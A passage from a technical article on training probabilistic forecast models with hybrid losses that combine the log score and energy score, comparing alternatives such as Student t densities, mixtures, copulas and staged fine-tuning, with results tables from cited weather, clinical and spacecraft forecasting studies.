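The hybrid also rewards density spikes without limit. Suppose 5% of electricity prices sit exactly at a legal cap, and a forecaster puts 5% of the probability in a narrow spike at the cap. Each tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the average log score by 0.115 nats. The energy score hardly changes, so the hybrid falls without bound for every λ. The same happens when a flexible network memorizes its training outcomes, because the energy score also improves as the spread shrinks.

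Nor does the sum remove infinite scores, because any outcome with zero forecast density gives an infinite total.

Capping the log score deals with outliers more directly. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) describes a rainfall network whose loss caps each case's log score at 100 nats before averaging, so that one extreme observation can't dominate the gradient. A capped score is improper, but the distortion is tiny at this level, because a standard normal forecast reaches 100 nats only about 14 standard deviations from its mean. But a case beyond the cap has no effect on training, even when the extreme was real.

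### Changing the forecast instead of the loss

All the hybrid fits in the table are normal distributions, and the data are not normal. A different density does better than any choice of λ:

| Forecast | Expected log score, nats | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 0.93 |
| Equal mixture of the log score fit and the CRPS fit | 2.07 | 0.94 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 1.73 | 0.91 |

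The t distribution beats the best normal by 0.58 nats on the log score and matches the lowest CRPS that any normal can reach, even though nobody tuned its parameters to these data. It also avoids the huge penalties that a normal distribution receives for outliers.

The mixture averages the two fitted densities instead of the two losses. Wessel and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging, called linear pooling, to balance forecasts of strong and ordinary winds. It works here because a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal has heavier tails than a single normal with the same variance. It requires training two models, but no decision about units.

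### Separate scores for the marginals and the dependence

A copula model has one set of parameters for the individual variables and another for the dependence between them. The forecaster can fit the individual distributions with the CRPS, hold them fixed, and then fit the copula by likelihood. Each parameter is fitted with only one score, so no λ is needed.

*Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* tests this on one climate dataset and three sets of hospital records. The table shows how much each change improved the forecasts.

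| Dataset | Energy score, from fitting the marginals by CRPS | Energy score, from adding the copula | Log score per value, from adding the copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| PhysioNet'12 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.30 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.38 |

On these datasets, the energy score ranged from about 0.5 to 1.6 and responded mainly to the marginals, while the log score improved clearly with the copula. This fits the earlier results on wrong correlations. The paper's likelihood tables leave out the CRPS-trained version, so they don't show how much the switch to CRPS training worsened the log score.

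The division works best with flexible marginals. With the normal marginal fitted to the contaminated data by the CRPS, an outcome of 10 lies 9.1 forecast standard deviations from the mean. The outlier therefore enters the likelihood of a Gaussian copula almost unchanged and again distorts the estimated correlations.

### One score for training, the other as a check

A model with an exact density can be trained on one score and checked with the other, so it can benefit from both without a hybrid. *Semi-Autoregressive Energy Flows* (2022) trains normalizing flows on an energy objective, which avoids calculating determinants during training and allows more flexible networks. The trained flows still have an exact likelihood, so the log score can serve as an independent check. The paper reports that these flows produce better samples, and generate them faster, than equivalent networks trained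 by maximum likelihood.

The check is informative when it compares two versions of one model. On the contaminated data, the CRPS fit is 1.16 nats worse than the log score fit, which shows that the family is wrong. This gap is not visible in a hybrid score, which gives only one total. Marcotte and colleagues found that the variogram score tended to be powerful where the CRPS and energy score were weak, and vice versa, which is another reason to keep the scores separate. They suggest learning combinations of scores from their benchmark as future work.

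### Training in stages

Another option is to train on one loss and then fine-tune on the other. Likelihood pretraining could help a network learn the dependence between variables, for which the energy score provides only a weak gradient. A short energy-score stage could then reduce the influence of outliers.

If the last stage runs long enough, its score determines the final fit. On the contaminated data, tuning with the CRPS moves σ from 2.44 to 1.10, and any other starting value also leads to 1.10. Stopping early leaves σ between its starting value and 1.10, so the number of steps and the learning rate act as an implicit λ.

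Weather models provide most of the evidence for staged training. *U-Cast* (2026) first trains a network to give a single forecast by minimizing absolute error, which is the CRPS of a single-valued forecast. It then fine-tunes the network on the CRPS with two samples per case. This second stage is more computationally demanding but takes only 15% of the training budget. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained model on the fair CRPS of one-day forecasts for 500 updates, and then on two-day forecasts. The two-day stage reduced the error of the ensemble mean at every lead time reported. Both papers use the CRPS of separate variables, so they don't show that the joint energy score would work as well.

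*PathFM* (2026), a generative model of multivariate trajectories, comes closer. Its last stage uses the CRPS of each time step, and one experiment added the joint energy score for 2,000 updates. This changed the model's summary score by only 0.00002 from 0.5252 (95% interval −0.00079 to 0.00080). Adding the CRPS of each path's mean and maximum made the summary score significantly worse. In practice, adding a second proper loss can therefore fail to improve a model or make it worse.

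### Composite losses that researchers have tested

Wessel and colleagues, in their work on tail calibration, trained models of UK wind speed on

CRPS + γ · threshold-weighted CRPS

with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. The weighted score is only proper, but the sum is strictly proper. It equals a single CRPS with weight 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it. Both parts are in m/s, but they differ in typical size, so γ still has to come from experiments. The table compares this loss with the CRPS plus a direct penalty on tail miscalibration, both with γ = 5. Each entry is the improvement over training on the CRPS alone, and negative values mean that the model got worse.

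| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | 45% |
| Regression | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | 65% |
| Neural network, parametric output | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | 10% | 49% |
| Neural network, parametric output | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | 2% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | 1% | 49% |
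| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | 57% |

The weighted CRPS nearly halved the tail calibration error for all three models while barely worsening their CRPS. It worsened overall calibration only for the regression, the least flexible model. The penalty did much more harm. The −187% figure exaggerates that harm, though, because the regression's overall calibration error was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms.

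Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times and found that the copies had almost the same CRPS but very different tail calibration. Fine-tuning on the combined loss, which includes the weighted CRPS, reduced these differences. They suggest that forecasters could also treat the losses as separate objectives and look for models that no other model beats on every loss. Forecasters would then see the trade-off before choosing a weight.

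Lakatos combined the energy score with the variogram score to correct weather ensembles at several stations at once. The sum is strictly proper because the energy score is. The study used eight-member forecasts of sunshine at 18 stations in Chile and 51-member forecasts of visibility at 30 stations in central Europe. The best weights on the energy and variogram scores differed between the two problems even after rescaling, at 0.9 and 0.1 for sunshine and 0.3 and 0.7 for visibility. The table gives the average CRPS at single stations as a percentage of the raw ensemble's.

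| Training loss | Sunshine | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 40.8% | 62.9% |
| Energy score | 43.2% | 64.5% |
| Energy and variogram scores | 42.9% | 63.7% |

The CRPS-trained network was best at single stations, as expected. On the sunshine data, the combined loss gave the best energy score, better even than training on the energy score itself. Matching the loss to the test can't explain this, because that would favour the energy-trained network. The variogram term probably gave a stronger signal about dependence than the energy score estimated from a few members. Lakatos chose the weights by counting significant Diebold–Mariano results against the reference forecasts. If those results came from the days used in the final comparison, the gains look somewhat better than they would on new data.

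*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) adds a different kind of second term to its main loss, which is the fair CRPS at each grid point. The second term is the fair CRPS of the logarithm of the forecast map's power at each spatial scale, and it made the power spectrum of the forecasts more realistic. Changing the units changes the main loss but not the second term, because it shifts every log power equally.

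No published experiment appears to compare the sum of the log score and the joint energy score with each score alone. *Continuous-Time Probabilistic Correctors for Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Based Spacecraft Trajectory Forecasting* (Shahid, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trains a network to predict the error of a NASA orbit simulator in three coordinates, as a multivariate t distribution. The loss adds the log score, the CRPS of each coordinate and a penalty on the network's internal noise, all with weight 1. In the paper's formulas, the log score is averaged over time steps but the CRPS is summed, so their relative weight depends on the length of the forecast as well as on the units.

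Averaged over six test periods, the mean squared error four days ahead was 0.107 with this loss and 0.171 for a similar network trained on the CRPS and the noise penalty. The normalized squared distance between the true error and the forecast mean, measured relative to the forecast covariance, should average 1. It was 1.14 with the full loss and about 3,400 without the log score. However, the second network also lacked the part that outputs a t distribution, and no version used the log score without the CRPS, so the gain may come entirely from the t distribution and its likelihood. An experiment could settle this by training one network on each score and on several mixtures, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and reporting both scores on new data.

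### When a hybrid is worth using

Four conditions make a hybrid reasonable:

- The model has an exact density, and its energy score is cheap to compute or to estimate from samples.
- The family is known to be too simple, and the forecaster can't replace it, for instance because the software that uses the forecasts accepts only a mean and a covariance matrix.
- Users need both sensible densities and small errors in the units of the data.
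- The forecaster sets the weight in advance or chooses it on data that play no part in the final evaluation.

If the family can change, a heavier-tailed density or a mixture is the better first step. If the family is adequate and the data are clean, the log score alone uses the data most efficiently, and the energy part adds computation for no gain. If the model produces only samples, the energy score or a sum of scores over small groups of variables is the practical choice. For comparing finished forecasts, an evaluator can report both scores, which avoids choosing λ and shows where their rankings differ.
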